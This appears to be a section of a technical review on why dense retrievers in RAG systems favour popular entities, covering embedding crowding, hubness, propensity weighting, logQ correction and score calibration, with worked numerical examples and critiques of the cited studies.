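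### Passages with the expected answer

A retriever built on a language model also inherits that model's knowledge, and this affects which answers it finds. Avigad and colleagues tested retrievers on pairs of sentences that differ only in the answer they give. For a question about Mukul Roy's citizenship, one sentence gives India and the other gives Bulgaria. Both address the question, so a retriever that looked only for statements of Roy's citizenship would score them equally. Across 1,000 such pairs for each retriever, DPR scored the sentence with the more probable answer higher 62.5% of the time, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B did so 94.6% of the time.

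A harder test compares the Bulgarian sentence with one saying that Roy died in India, which contains the expected answer but doesn't address citizenship. An ideal retriever would never prefer the second sentence, but the eight retrievers preferred such sentences in 36.6% (DPR) to 65.0% (Qwen3-Embedding-8B) of cases. The rates varied greatly by question type. For birthplaces, they ranged from 3.6% for Qwen3-Embedding-4B to 64.4% for Spider, an older retriever.

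These percentages overstate how often the bias occurs in practice, because the researchers kept only pairs in which the retriever's language model rated the expected answer as more probable. That answer was also the one recorded in Wikidata, so favouring it would often help. The risk is greater with obscure entities, because the language model is more likely to rate a wrong answer as more probable. If it rates "Indian" as the most probable nationality for a little-known politician with an Indian name, a page that correctly gives another nationality may rank too low to reach the generator.

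Avigad and colleagues didn't test that case directly, but they did study questions with several correct answers, using passages from a real collection. When answers were equally correct, every retriever they tested tended to rank evidence for those its language model rated probable above evidence for those it rated improbable. An assistant asked for a director's films might therefore find only the famous ones.

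The bias doesn't seem to come mainly from relevance labels. The answers that the language model predicted before any retrieval training still correlated with the finished retriever's preferences. For DPR, the correlation was 0.22 with predictions measured before retrieval training and 0.21 with those measured after. For Qwen3-Embedding-4B, it was 0.46 before and 0.52 after. Contriever's correlation was only 0.13 before and 0.29 after, so retrieval training matters more for some models than for others.

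### Popular subjects crowd out obscure ones

Even a retriever trained on ideal labels has to embed every document in the same space. A question about the Colorado River in Argentina may be embedded near hundreds of passages about the American one, and only k passages can go to the generator. *The Crowded Embedding Space* (Ashrafi and Roth, 2026) models this competition mathematically.

Picture the question as a point and draw a ball around it that just reaches the right document. Any other document inside the ball is closer to the question and so outranks the right one. If documents are scattered at random and independently of each other, the number inside the ball follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance that there are none is

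P(success) ≈ exp(−density × volume)

The average number of competitors is the density of documents near the question (the number per unit of volume) multiplied by the volume of the ball. If the ball has a volume of 0.001 and the density is 100, the average is 0.1 and the right document comes first 90% of the time. If the collection then grows while the question and the right document stay the same, that rate falls to 37% at a density of 1,000, where the average is 1, and to 14% at a density of 2,000.

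A system that passes on L documents instead of one can tolerate more competitors, but its success rate then falls more suddenly. Ashrafi and Roth put the critical number of popular documents at

N_c = L / I_min

where I is the chance that a randomly chosen popular document lands inside the ball, and I_min is the smallest such chance for any of the obscure questions. If L is 10 and the chance is 0.00005 for every question, N_c is 200,000. Under the Poisson assumption, the right document makes the top ten 97% of the time when there are 100,000 popular documents, 46% of the time at 200,000 and 0.5% of the time at 400,000.

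The paper argues that collapse comes much sooner in practice because real documents form clusters. In a simulation with clusters, the critical number fell from about 200,000 to 5,000. But the clustered version also made the average document about 72 times as likely to land inside the ball, so the simulation doesn't show how much of the fall is due to clustering.

Ashrafi and Roth then tested the idea on real data by adding competing items while keeping the target items the same. When there were few competitors, the top result was nearly always correct.

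| Items to find | Competing items | Top result right |
|---|---|---|
| 100 rewordings of Quora questions | Other Quora questions | Below 60% with about 200,000 competitors |
| 100 newsgroup posts on Mac hardware | Posts on 19 other topics | About 20% with 15,000 |
| 50 photos of otters | Photos of 24 similar mammals | Below 30% with nearly 12,000 |
| 50 plots of film noirs | Action, thriller and crime plots | Below 20% with about 2,000 |

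Returning up to ten results instead of one helped only modestly. These results show that competition can be severe, but they are weaker evidence about obscure facts. The Quora questions were sampled at random rather than chosen for obscurity, so that experiment mainly shows that any search gets harder as a collection grows. The decline in that experiment began at about 25,000 competitors and was close to the gradual decline predicted by the formula for a single result. The researchers also removed only exact copies of the right answers, so another rewording of the same question would have counted as a mistake.

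In the newsgroup test, the "right" post for each query was the Mac hardware post whose embedding was most similar to the query's. Retrieval was therefore guaranteed to succeed when there were no competing posts, and a PC hardware post counted as wrong even if it answered the query better. The film test measured only whether a noir plot's nearest neighbour was also a noir. None of the experiments used a factual question with one correct page.

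A natural remedy is a cross-encoder, a model that processes the question and a document together to give a more careful score. It is too slow to run on a whole collection, so systems use it to rerank a shortlist. Ashrafi and Roth compared one with a hypothetical perfect reranker on the newsgroup posts. The perfect reranker always picks the right post if the shortlist contains it, but it failed with short shortlists because the right post wasn't there. Shortlists of more than 100 posts improved its results, while the cross-encoder's results stagnated or got worse, apparently because it couldn't distinguish the right post from so many similar ones. Some of its errors may have been reasonable results, because the right post was defined by embedding similarity.

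The paper also considers what happens when a system keeps learning from its users. Its equations predict that documents' embeddings drift towards the questions people ask most, until the density of documents at each point of the space is

max(0, (1/C) × ln(g / τ))

where g is how often people ask questions at that point, C is a constant and τ is a threshold. Below the threshold, no documents remain near the questions. This complete disappearance depends on ignoring random noise in training. With any noise, the same equations leave some documents everywhere.

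Ashrafi and Roth simulated the process with 50 film noir plots and 500 crime and mystery plots, which started in well-separated clusters. At each step, they drew a question, which concerned the larger group 98% of the time, and moved every sufficiently similar plot towards it. For about 1,500 steps, more than 80% of searches for noirs still succeeded, although the clusters moved steadily closer together. Within another 500 steps, the success rate fell below 10%, so a team that monitored only that rate would have had little warning.

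The simulated updates pull all similar documents towards a question, whether or not they answer it. Retriever training usually pushes wrong documents away as well, which would counteract the collapse. Many RAG systems also don't update their document embeddings after indexing. The simulation shows how a feedback loop could erase a minority, but not that this is happening in any deployed assistant.

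The model also assumes that each question has only one right document. If there are several, the threshold rises, because only the nearest one has to be retrieved. The experiments used small embedding models, with 384 dimensions for text and 512 for images. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (Lopez Fune, 2026) gives 768 to 3,072 as the usual range for current systems. In Ashrafi and Roth's simulations, more dimensions delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it.

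The formula, taken literally, predicts the most failures where documents are densest, which is among popular subjects. Ashrafi and Roth accept this but reply that someone searching there still gets something close to what they wanted. That is good enough for film recommendations, but a nearby page doesn't help someone who needs one particular fact. Retrievers can probably still find popular facts in dense areas because many pages state them, so at least one is likely to be near the question.

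If so, crowding should mainly affect obscure entities that resemble popular ones, such as namesakes or little-known players in a popular sport. The only page on an unusual subject could be easy to find even if few people have heard of the subject. Comparing hit rates for obscure entities in dense and sparse parts of the space would test this and help separate the effect of crowding from that of labels.

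### Hubs appear in too many results

Some documents appear in the results for a great many questions, including ones they don't answer. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) describe the general phenomenon in *Hubs in Space*. For each point x in a dataset, they count N_k(x), the number of other points that have x among their k nearest neighbours. Points with very high counts are hubs, and points with counts at or near zero are antihubs. The equivalent count in retrieval is the number of questions for which a document ranks in the top k.

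The average count is fixed, since every question has exactly k places to fill. What matters is how unevenly documents share those places, which researchers usually measure by skewness:

skewness = average of (N_k − μ)³ / σ³

where μ is the mean count and σ its standard deviation. Skewness is 0 when the counts are spread symmetrically around the mean, and large and positive when most documents have low counts and a few have enormous ones.

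Hubs can form without popular subjects, biased labels or even text. Radovanović and colleagues scattered 10,000 points uniformly at random and counted how often each point appeared among the five nearest neighbours of the others. The skewness of these counts was 0.12 in three dimensions, 1.54 in 20 and 5.45 in 100. It reached 19.2 in 100 dimensions when the points came from a normal distribution. Across 50 real datasets, the correlation between dimension and skewness was 0.62. Lopez Fune found the same trend in samples of 500 random points from seven kinds of distribution, but did not test any real embeddings.

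Retrievers favour some documents because those documents lie near the average position of the questions, which gives them a small advantage that matters more as dimensions are added. A document's average squared distance from the questions equals its squared distance from their average position plus the spread of the questions around that position. The spread is the same for every document, so a document near the centre is, on average, closer to the questions. In three dimensions, differences between individual questions usually outweigh this advantage. In hundreds of dimensions, distances become nearly equal, so even a small advantage can decide which document is nearest.

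Cosine similarity, which compares the directions of embeddings and ignores their lengths, avoids the problem when directions are evenly spread. Radovanović and colleagues saw no such skew when they used it on normally distributed points. But real text embeddings tend to occupy a narrow cone rather than spread evenly, and a document in the middle of the cone has the same kind of advantage.

Hubs are much worse in some systems than in others. A mild case comes from *MINER* (2026), a study of image search with 8,231 queries and 3,248 images. With ten results per query, each image would appear about 25 times if all images appeared equally often. The most frequent image appeared 212 times, and 1.6% of the images never appeared. The skewness of these counts was 2.35.

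*HypRAG* (Madhu, Bui et al., 2026) measured far more severe cases on 100,000 web passages and 6,980 questions, again with ten results each. It compared ways of combining the embeddings of a passage's words into one. A conventional model that averaged them had a skewness of 71.3 and never retrieved 74.3% of the passages. A model that used the embedding of a single summary token had a skewness of 141.4 and never retrieved 97.45%. The paper's own method, which gives more weight to specific words, reduced the figures to 17.0 and 61.6%.

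The shares of passages never retrieved sound worse than they are, and the skewness figures are better evidence of hubs. All the questions together can retrieve at most 69,800 different passages, so at least 30.2% must be left out, and about 50% would be if each question drew its ten passages at random. The conventional model left out about 24 percentage points more than chance would, and some of that excess is appropriate because many of the passages answer none of the questions.

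*HypRAG* also gives an example of how hubs affect answers. One retriever searched a Samsung television manual for the "Bixby guide", a tutorial for the voice assistant, and returned general passages about picture quality, smart-home devices and aerials. It returned similarly generic passages for every question in the test, so a fault in the set-up seems at least as likely a cause as ordinary hubness. The generator replied that the passages didn't mention the guide. Another retriever found passages that mentioned Bixby but not the guide, and the generator supplied the missing details from general knowledge. An obviously irrelevant hub may therefore lead the generator to abstain, while a related passage that lacks the answer may lead it to a confident error, but one question can't establish that.

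To identify harmful hubs, researchers have to count only the lists where a page is irrelevant. If 300 of 1,000 questions are about the American Colorado River, its page belongs in 300 lists. A glossary of river terms that also appears in 300 lists but answers only two of the questions takes up places that other pages need. The glossary's advantage comes from the position of its embedding, so a page about an obscure village could have the same advantage.

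Hubs therefore cause popularity bias only if they tend to be pages on popular subjects, or if pages on obscure subjects tend to be antihubs. None of these studies sorted its hubs by popularity. A link between hubs and popularity is plausible, because a relevance prior raises a document's score for every question, just as a central position does. A retriever trained to prefer broad overviews of mainstream topics could turn some of those overviews into hubs.

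Ashrafi and Roth propose a different link, in which popular regions act as hubs because they contain so many documents, but this effect is crowding rather than hubness. The crowding formula assumes that points are scattered by a uniform Poisson process, and Radovanović and colleagues cite earlier proofs that such points should produce no hubs in most settings. A thousand ordinary passages about the American river can crowd out the Argentine one even if no single passage appears unusually often.

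### What reweighting could change

The relevance prior is the clearest sampling problem among these causes. Annotators were more likely to see and mark some kinds of page than others, and propensity weighting was designed to correct this kind of imbalance. The planted-tag experiment suggests that weighting could work, because the bias disappeared when relevant and unjudged documents had the tag equally often. Weighting is a less promising remedy for search-by-answer bias, since much of that bias appears to come from the language model's original training, which involved no relevance labels.

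Crowding and hubs are geometric effects. Ashrafi and Roth argue that popular topics would dominate the results even with perfectly balanced training data, but they didn't test this, and they may be too pessimistic about crowding. When Sciavolino and colleagues trained DPR on more birthplace questions, its hit rate on birthplaces nearly tripled, even though it still searched all of Wikipedia. In the formula, better training can shrink the volume by placing questions closer to the right pages, even if the number of documents stays the same. Reweighting might do some of this for obscure entities. It is less likely to remove hubs, which form even among random points, so correcting them probably requires adjusting the scores or embeddings directly.

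## Can weighting the training data by propensity correct the bias?

Propensity weighting can correct bias that comes from uneven labelling, as long as every kind of page had some chance of getting a label and someone can estimate that chance. But when obscure entities have very few labels, the corrected training signal is noisy. No published study appears to have tested whether the method helps a text retriever with obscure entities, so the evidence comes from recommenders, search clicks and two related retrieval experiments.

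### How weighting removes the bias

Suppose a team wants its retriever to work well on N facts. Let δ be the retriever's loss on a fact, a number that is higher the worse it ranks the right page. The team wants to minimise the average loss,

R = (1/N) × Σ δ

but it can compute δ only for facts whose right page has a label. Let p be a fact's propensity, here the probability that it gets a label, and let o be 1 if it got one and 0 if it didn't. Inverse propensity weighting estimates the average loss as

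R̂ = (1/N) × Σ o × δ / p

If annotators repeated the labelling many times, o would average p for each fact, so o × δ / p would average p × δ / p = δ. R̂ would therefore average R, which makes it an unbiased estimate of R. This holds however uneven the propensities are, as long as they are correct and above zero for every fact.

Survey statisticians and medical researchers used this estimator before recommender researchers did. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) applied it to recommendation, arguing that showing someone a film is like giving a patient a drug because researchers see only the outcomes of the treatments people received. People mostly rate films they like, so low ratings are scarce in the data.

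To show how misleading such data can be, the group filled in the missing entries in a table of film ratings, hid about 95% of the table in a realistic pattern and scored two sets of predictions. One set gave five stars to some one-star films, and the other gave five stars to some four-star films. Their true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars. On the visible ratings, the errors appeared to be 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse predictions looked far better. With weighting, the estimates averaged 0.102 and 0.026, matching the true errors. A retrieval test can mislead in the same way if nearly all its questions are about famous entities.

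Weighting also improved training. Schnabel and colleagues trained a recommender on ratings of songs that Yahoo users had chosen to rate, then tested it on ratings of randomly chosen songs. Weighting cut the mean squared error from 1.891 to 0.989. On ratings of coats from a simulated online shop, it cut the error much less, from 1.202 to 1.093.

*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) extended the method to search clicks. Users click only on results they look at, and they look at lower results less often. If they look at the tenth result a tenth as often as the first, the method counts a click on the tenth ten times as much. It needs propensities only for clicked results, which is convenient because a missing click may mean either that the page was irrelevant or that nobody looked at it. In simulations, an unweighted ranker hardly improved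 with more clicks, while a weighted one approached the quality of a ranker trained on complete human judgments. With few clicks, though, the unweighted ranker did better.

### What the propensity would be in RAG

In RAG, a fact's propensity would be the chance that the retriever's training data includes a label or click linking a question about the fact to the right page. For that to happen, someone has to ask about the fact, an earlier search has to return the page, and an annotator or user has to mark or click it. If the chances of these steps are 10%, 50% and 20%, the propensity is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01 and the weight is 100.

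Including the first step makes every fact count equally, however rarely people ask about it. A company that wants the highest accuracy across all its users' questions would leave the step out, which gives a weight of 1 / (0.5 × 0.2) = 10 and makes every question that people ask count equally. Its retriever would then learn less from obscure facts.

Search engines can measure propensities by experiment. For seven days, Joachims and colleagues swapped the top result on a search engine for scientific articles with one at a random rank between 1 and 21, and compared how often users clicked on the same result at different ranks. The lowest propensity was about 0.12, so no click needed a weight much above 8. Because swapping gives some users worse results, *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation* (Ai, Bi and colleagues, 2018) introduced a way to learn the propensities and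 the ranking together from ordinary clicks.

Both methods estimate the effect of a page's rank, which can change from one search to the next. The popularity of the page's subject hardly changes, and no experiment can vary it. So if a page about an obscure village has few clicks, it is hard to tell whether few people saw it or whether it answers few questions.

For labels, the method that Schnabel and colleagues used on the Yahoo songs seems more suitable. It compares the biased data with a small random sample. A team could pick facts from its collection at random, count how many concern obscure entities, and calculate

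P(labelled | obscure) = P(obscure | labelled) × P(labelled) / P(obscure)

If half of all facts are obscure, about a quarter of all facts have labels, and 2% of the labelled facts are obscure, then an obscure fact's propensity is 0.02 × 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.01. This calculation gives every obscure fact the same propensity, although some are surely more likely to be labelled than others.

Underestimating propensity is riskier than overestimating it. A fact with true propensity p and estimated propensity p̂ counts p / p̂ times instead of once. If the true value is 0.01, an obscure fact counts a fifth as much as it should when the estimate is 0.05, and five times as much as it should when the estimate is 0.002. In simulations by Joachims and colleagues, estimates that were too high still beat no weighting, but estimates that were too low could do harm.

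Many recommender studies don't measure propensities at all and simply assume that they follow a power of the number of times people have interacted with an item. Onishi, Hayashi and Kamigaito (2025), in *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders*, argue that this penalises popular items too heavily. They replace the power law with an S-shaped curve that levels off for items that nearly everyone has already had a chance to see:

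p = σ(α + β × log(count + 1))

Here σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, β sets how steep the curve is, and α sets its midpoint. If counts run from 1 to 100,000 and β is 0.5, the rarest item gets about 15 times the weight of the most popular one. Under a square-root law, it would get 316 times the weight.

On a large set of film ratings, the new weights raised the share of films that appeared in anyone's top 100 by more than 280% without reducing accuracy. Retrieving a wider range of pages helps RAG only if those pages answer the questions. Onishi and colleagues also apply their weights to the scores of the finished model, so their result provides little evidence about weighting during training.

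### When ten labels stand in for a thousand facts

Suppose a collection has 1,000 facts about famous entities and 1,000 about obscure ones. Annotators label each famous fact with probability 0.5 and each obscure fact with probability 0.01. The training data then contains about 500 famous facts and 10 obscure ones, so obscure facts make up only 2% of it. Weighting each fact by the inverse of its labeling probability gives famous facts a weight of 2 and obscure facts a weight of 100. Each group then has a total weight of about 1,000, which matches its true size.

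Now suppose the retriever fails on 10% of the famous facts and 50% of the obscure ones, or 30% of all facts. The unweighted labels suggest a failure rate of

(50 + 5) / 510 = 10.8%

and the weighted labels give the right answer:

(50 × 2 + 5 × 100) / 2,000 = 30%

But after weighting, each failure on an obscure fact moves the estimate by five percentage points. Over repeated labelling, the estimate would have a standard deviation of about 11 points, compared with about 2 points if annotators had spread the same number of labels evenly over all the facts. Training has the same problem, because ten examples carry half the total weight.

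Researchers often express this loss of precision as an effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would be as informative:

(Σ w)² / Σ w² = 2,000² / (500 × 2² + 10 × 100²) ≈ 39

The team has 510 labels but only about as much precision as 39 equally weighted ones would give.

Clipping reduces the noise by raising every propensity below some threshold to that threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, the weight of each obscure fact falls from 100 to 20 and the effective sample size rises to 240. But some of the bias comes back, because obscure facts now have a sixth of the total weight instead of half. Joachims and colleagues found that clipping improved their weighted ranker when there were few clicks.

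Self-normalisation divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N. Suppose annotators happen to label 14 obscure facts and the retriever fails on seven of them. The ordinary estimate is (100 + 700) / 2,000 = 40%, while the self-normalised estimate is 800 / 2,400 = 33%, much closer to the true 30%. This helps a team measure a retriever but not train one. As Schnabel and colleagues point out, self-normalisation doesn't change which model has the lowest estimated loss, because it divides every model's loss by the same number.

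Another option is to penalize extreme weights during training, as Raja and Vats (2025) did for a film recommender in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems*. They report steadier training, and better results with weighting than without. Their estimates were best when exposure was moderately uneven, because extreme unevenness left too few useful examples. They also scored the recommenders with propensity weights, so their results are weaker evidence than a test on randomly chosen items would be.

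None of these methods helps with an entity that has no labels, because there is no labelled example to weight. In the example, 990 obscure facts have no label, and the ten labelled ones have to represent them. That works only if what the retriever learns from the ten also applies to the rest. Suppose 100 of the obscure facts concern people who share a name with someone famous. The chance that none of these facts has a label is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, reweighting the data cannot teach the retriever to tell such people from their famous namesakes.

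The problem is worse if annotators judged only pages that an earlier retriever had returned. Pages it never returned have a propensity of zero, so the estimate leaves them out even on average.

Weighting may also have little effect on large networks. A modern retriever may be able to fit ten examples almost perfectly, and their loss would then be close to zero even when multiplied by 100. The weights would mainly affect how quickly the retriever learns those examples.

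### Popular pages as wrong answers

Weighting the right answers doesn't change how training chooses the wrong ones. In the planted-tag experiment by Valentini and colleagues, the unjudged answers were skewed in the opposite direction from the relevant ones, so weighting only the relevant ones would have left the tag informative.

Retriever training usually goes through the labelled questions in small batches. To save computation, it treats the right pages for the other questions in the batch as wrong answers, which researchers call in-batch negatives. For each question, it minimises

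−log( exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + Σ exp(sᵢ)) )

where s⁺ is the score of the right page and the sᵢ are the scores of the wrong ones. A page that is the right answer to many questions appears in many batches. It therefore also serves as a wrong answer more often, and each time training pushes its score down. So this method already penalises popular pages.

Recommender developers commonly cancel this penalty with the logQ correction. During training, it subtracts log Q(d) from page d's score, where Q(d) is how often the page appears in batches. After training, the system uses the scores without the subtraction.

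Suppose that 90% of people who ask "How long is the Colorado River?" mean the American river and 10% mean the Argentine one. Let Q(d) be page d's share of all pages in the batches, which is 1% for the American page and 0.01% for the Argentine page. With enough wrong answers, uncorrected training makes exp(score) proportional to the chance that page d is right divided by Q(d), while corrected training makes it proportional to the chance itself.

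| | American river | Argentine river |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being the right page | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Frequency in batches | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Relative exp(score), uncorrected | 90 | 1,000 |
| Relative exp(score), corrected | 0.9 | 0.1 |

A retriever trained without the logQ correction ranks the Argentine river first and is wrong nine times out of ten, while one trained with it ranks the American river first. LogQ corrects for sampling bias, but it raises popular pages in the ranking, so a team that adopted it to help obscure entities could get the opposite result.

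If the question names Argentina, the correction matters much less. Suppose the Argentine page has a 99% chance of being right and the American page 1%. Uncorrected training scores them 9,900 and 1, and corrected training scores them 0.99 and 0.01, so both rank the Argentine page first. The correction matters more when the question is vague or the retriever makes poor use of a detail such as "Argentina".

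Khrylchenko, Baikalov and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the LogQ Correction*, found a flaw in the standard version. Its derivation assumes that training draws every page in the formula at random according to Q. The wrong answers do come from such a draw, but the right answer is always there. The revised version removes the right answer from the bottom of the fraction and multiplies the loss by

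w = 1 − P(right page)

where P(right page) is the probability that the model currently gives to the right page. A page at 95% gets a weight of 0.05, and one at 20% gets 0.8. This isn't a bonus for rare items, since a loss computed over the whole collection has the same factor built in.

In tests on Steam, a video game store, the group trained a model on earlier interactions and counted how often the next game a user chose was in its top 20. The rate was 9.9% without correction, 14.8% with the standard correction and 15.9% with the revised one. Drawing the wrong answers evenly from the whole catalogue raised it to 17.7%, because this method doesn't penalise popular games in the first place.

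The group also tested both corrections on a large music streaming service. The top 1,000 results contained 31.3% of the next day's listening without correction, 43.1% with the standard correction and 46.2% with the revised one. For the top ten, the figures were 6.8%, 7.6% and 7.0%. The revised correction is therefore useful for a recommender that passes a thousand songs to a second model for ranking, but the standard one did better in the top ten, which matters more for RAG. None of these results separate popular items from obscure ones, and the songs available for retrieval were mostly the service's two million most popular.

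The logQ correction carries over to text retrievers most directly when the same pages recur often in the training data and all the wrong answers come from the batch. Often neither condition holds. A song may have millions of plays, but a Wikipedia passage may be the right answer to only one or two training questions. Q(d) is then nearly the same for every passage, so subtracting its logarithm changes almost nothing. A famous river is popular because many different passages describe it, and counting how often each passage appears doesn't capture that.

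Text retrievers also commonly learn from hard negatives, which are passages that resemble the right answer but aren't labeled as relevant. How often a passage appears as a hard negative depends on the question, so a single frequency for each passage can't correct for it. For example, a passage about the American river is a likely hard negative for a question about the Argentine one, and lowering its score there teaches the retriever to tell the two rivers apart. When the question is about the American river, training may lower the Argentine passage's score instead.

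Dense retrievers have typically been trained with in-batch negatives and no logQ correction, yet they still favour famous entities. The penalty this training puts on popular pages is either weak in text retrieval or outweighed by other causes of popularity bias.

### Weighting rare paths in a knowledge graph

One of the closest tests uses a knowledge graph, a network in which relations such as "place of birth" connect entities. To answer "What town was Martin Luther King assassinated in?", a retriever must follow the relation "place of death" from King to Memphis, not "place of burial" to Atlanta. Some questions need a path of several relations.

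In *STAR*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that retrievers fail disproportionately on rare paths, which they define as the least frequent 20% in the training data. On the WebQSP question set, rare paths accounted for 55.5% of an earlier retriever's errors but only 17.9% of its correct results. Their retriever, STAR, gives each path a weight based on one over the number of times it occurs, then rescales the weights to between 0.5 and 3. The largest weight is therefore only six times the smallest, which avoids the extreme weights in the example with ten labels.

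STAR doesn't multiply the loss by these weights, as inverse propensity weighting does. Its published formula puts them next to the scores:

−log( w⁺ exp(s⁺) / (w⁺ exp(s⁺) + Σ wᵢ exp(sᵢ)) )

Since w × exp(s) equals exp(s + log w), each weight shifts the score during training, much as logQ does. Suppose a rare right path has a weight of 3, the only wrong path has a weight of 0.5, and both have the same score. The formula treats the right path as 3 / 3.5 = 86% likely instead of 50%, so training raises its score less than it would without weights. As printed, the formula should weaken learning from rare right paths, although the paper says it strengthens that learning.

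The weights still came with small gains. With weights added to the same retriever, errors involving rare paths fell from 6.7% to 5.8% of questions on WebQSP (about 15 fewer questions) and from 3.8% to 3.2% on CWQ, a set of more complex questions (about 21 fewer). Errors in which the retriever chose a path that merely sounded like the question fell by a similar amount, so the benefit may not be specific to rare paths.

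The complete system, which also uses a different architecture and harder training examples, beat the best earlier results by an average of 1.8 points in retrieval and 2.2 points in answer quality, but Li and colleagues don't report how much the weights alone improved the answers. STAR's weights also depend on how rare a path is, not on how obscure the entity is. "Place of birth" is a common path even when the person is almost unknown, so that person would get no extra weight.

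### Balancing where the evidence appears

Better evidence that correcting training data can improve answers comes from work on a different bias. Dense retrievers tend to favour documents with the relevant information near the beginning. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, tested whether training data causes this. They divided Wikipedia articles into thirds, had a language model write questions that only one third could answer, and used three other models to discard questions that didn't meet this condition. They then trained eight models on each of four sets of about 41,000 questions. Three sets each took their evidence from a single third of the articles, and the fourth drew equally on all the thirds.

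Every model came to favour the position that its training data favoured, and balanced data made performance much more even. Yu and colleagues balanced the data by choosing equal numbers of examples, without weights. They could discard most of their data because even their smallest group, questions about the middle of the longest articles, had 8,189 examples. In the earlier example with 510 labels, the same approach would leave only ten famous facts and ten obscure ones.

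The group then measured the effect on answers. It changed only the retriever, as a convincing test of a correction requires. The questions came from SQuAD, a standard set with answers in Wikipedia paragraphs. For each range of evidence positions, the group scored how well the words of the answers matched the reference answers (F1, out of 100), then measured unevenness as

1 − lowest score / highest score

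Compared with the worst of the three one-sided training sets, balanced training reduced unevenness by 77% with one retrieved passage (from 0.448 to 0.104) and by 84% with five (from 0.335 to 0.055). Ordinary training data is unlikely to be so one-sided, so the improvement in practice would probably be smaller.

With five passages, balancing also lowered the score for early evidence only slightly. When the evidence was in the first 100 characters, the retriever trained only on evidence from the beginning scored 64.9 and the balanced one scored 63.5. For evidence beyond the first 500 characters, balancing raised the score from 43.2 to 60.1. The average rose from 54.3 to 62.4.

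However, balanced training looked worse on standard tests whose evidence mostly comes early. On FEVER, the set of claims to check against Wikipedia, its average retrieval score was 0.357, compared with 0.491 for training on beginnings. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims whose evidence is more spread out, balanced training scored higher, at 0.393 compared with 0.351. A correction for popularity could look just as bad on a test made up mostly of famous entities, even if it worked.

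When the retriever missed the right passage, answers scored 12.0–14.4, below the 16.9–19.3 scored on the same questions with no passages. Yu and colleagues infer from this that the generator abstained. But a confident error copied from the wrong passage would also score close to zero, so we can't tell from these scores whether better retrieval prevented confident errors or only refusals.

Position is easier to isolate than popularity. The researchers could write questions about the beginning, middle and end of the same article and change nothing else, but they couldn't make the article's subject more or less famous in the same way. A retriever's underlying language model was also trained on far less text about obscure entities than about famous ones, and balancing the later training data doesn't fill that gap. The experiment used no hard negatives either, so its results may not carry over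 to retrievers trained with them.

### What a direct test would have to settle

The evidence is mixed on whether a few heavily weighted labels could help a retriever find other obscure entities. *With Argus Eyes* cites results on EntityQuestions as evidence that dense retrievers generalise mainly to common entities seen in training. If so, ten labelled obscure facts can't substitute for the other 990, whatever their weight. But in the experiment by Sciavolino and colleagues, DPR's hit rate on birthplaces nearly tripled after training on extra questions about other people. This suggests that some of what a retriever learns applies to names it has never seen.

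Researchers could test this directly by training the same retriever on the same labels with no weights, clipped weights and full weights, then comparing hit rates for obscure entities that have labels and those that don't. If hit rates improved only for the labelled entities, the retriever would need more labels rather than larger weights. *RPDR* adds labels by generating training questions about rare entities.

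## Can calibrating or adjusting ranking scores correct it?

A team can also correct a retriever's output without retraining the retriever. The team can rearrange the results to match a target mix, convert the scores into accurate probabilities of relevance, or subtract an estimated bias from each score. Matching a target mix does little for a question that clearly names one entity. Accurate probabilities could help an assistant decline to answer when it has found nothing reliable. Only subtraction directly targets a retriever's bias toward certain pages, but its best-documented tests concern other biases.

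### Matching the results to a target mix

Suppose 70% of the films someone has watched are dramas and 30% are comedies. If every drama scores slightly higher than every comedy, a recommender that ranks by score alone will recommend only dramas. In 2018, Steck proposed choosing the list that maximises

(1 − λ) × (sum of the items' scores) − λ × KL(p, q)

Here p is the mix of genres in the viewer's history, q is the mix in the list, and λ sets how much relevance to give up for a closer match. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

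KL(p, q) = Σ p(g) × log(p(g) / q(g))

where the sum runs over the genres g. It is zero when the two mixes are the same. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a survey, reports that most later studies use it too. The divergence would be infinite if the list left out a genre that the viewer watches, so the method replaces q with (1 − α) × q + α × p, where α is small.

*Addressing the Multistakeholder Impact of Popularity Bias in Recommendation Through Calibration* (2020) applied the idea to popularity. It replaced genres with three groups of items (popular, moderately popular and obscure) and used a symmetric variant of the KL divergence. If 40% of the films in a viewer's history are obscure, about 40% of the recommended films should be too. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) compares the whole range of popularity instead of using fixed groups. If 80% of the films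 in a viewer's history have fewer than 10,000 views but only half of their recommendations do, the recommendations are too popular for that viewer.

These methods base their target on a person's past choices, which are a reasonable guide to taste, but a factual question has no such history. The target could instead be how often people use a name for each person or thing that shares it, but this preserves the bias. *TABi* (Leszczynski, Fu and colleagues, 2022) reports that 93% of mentions of "George Washington" in a sample of Wikipedia refer to the president. A list of five passages matched to that share would have 4.65 places for the president and 0.35 for all the other George Washingtons together.

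Passages can't be split, so the result depends on how the team groups the other Washingtons. The table gives the KL divergence (lower is better) for two lists, using natural logarithms and an α of 0.01.

| List of five passages | All others as one group (7%) | Seven others as separate groups (1% each) |
|---|---|---|
| Five about the president | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Four about the president, one about someone else | 0.07 | 0.38 |

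If the others form one group, they get one place between them. If each is a separate group, the president gets all five places.

An even split between the president and everyone else would give two or three of the five places to passages about other people, displacing evidence about the president. Suppose the five best passages about him contain the answer to a question about him 85% of the time, and the two best 70% of the time. If 93% of questions are about him, cutting his share from five places to two lowers the overall hit rate by about 14 percentage points, while gains on the other 7% of questions can raise it by at most 7 points.

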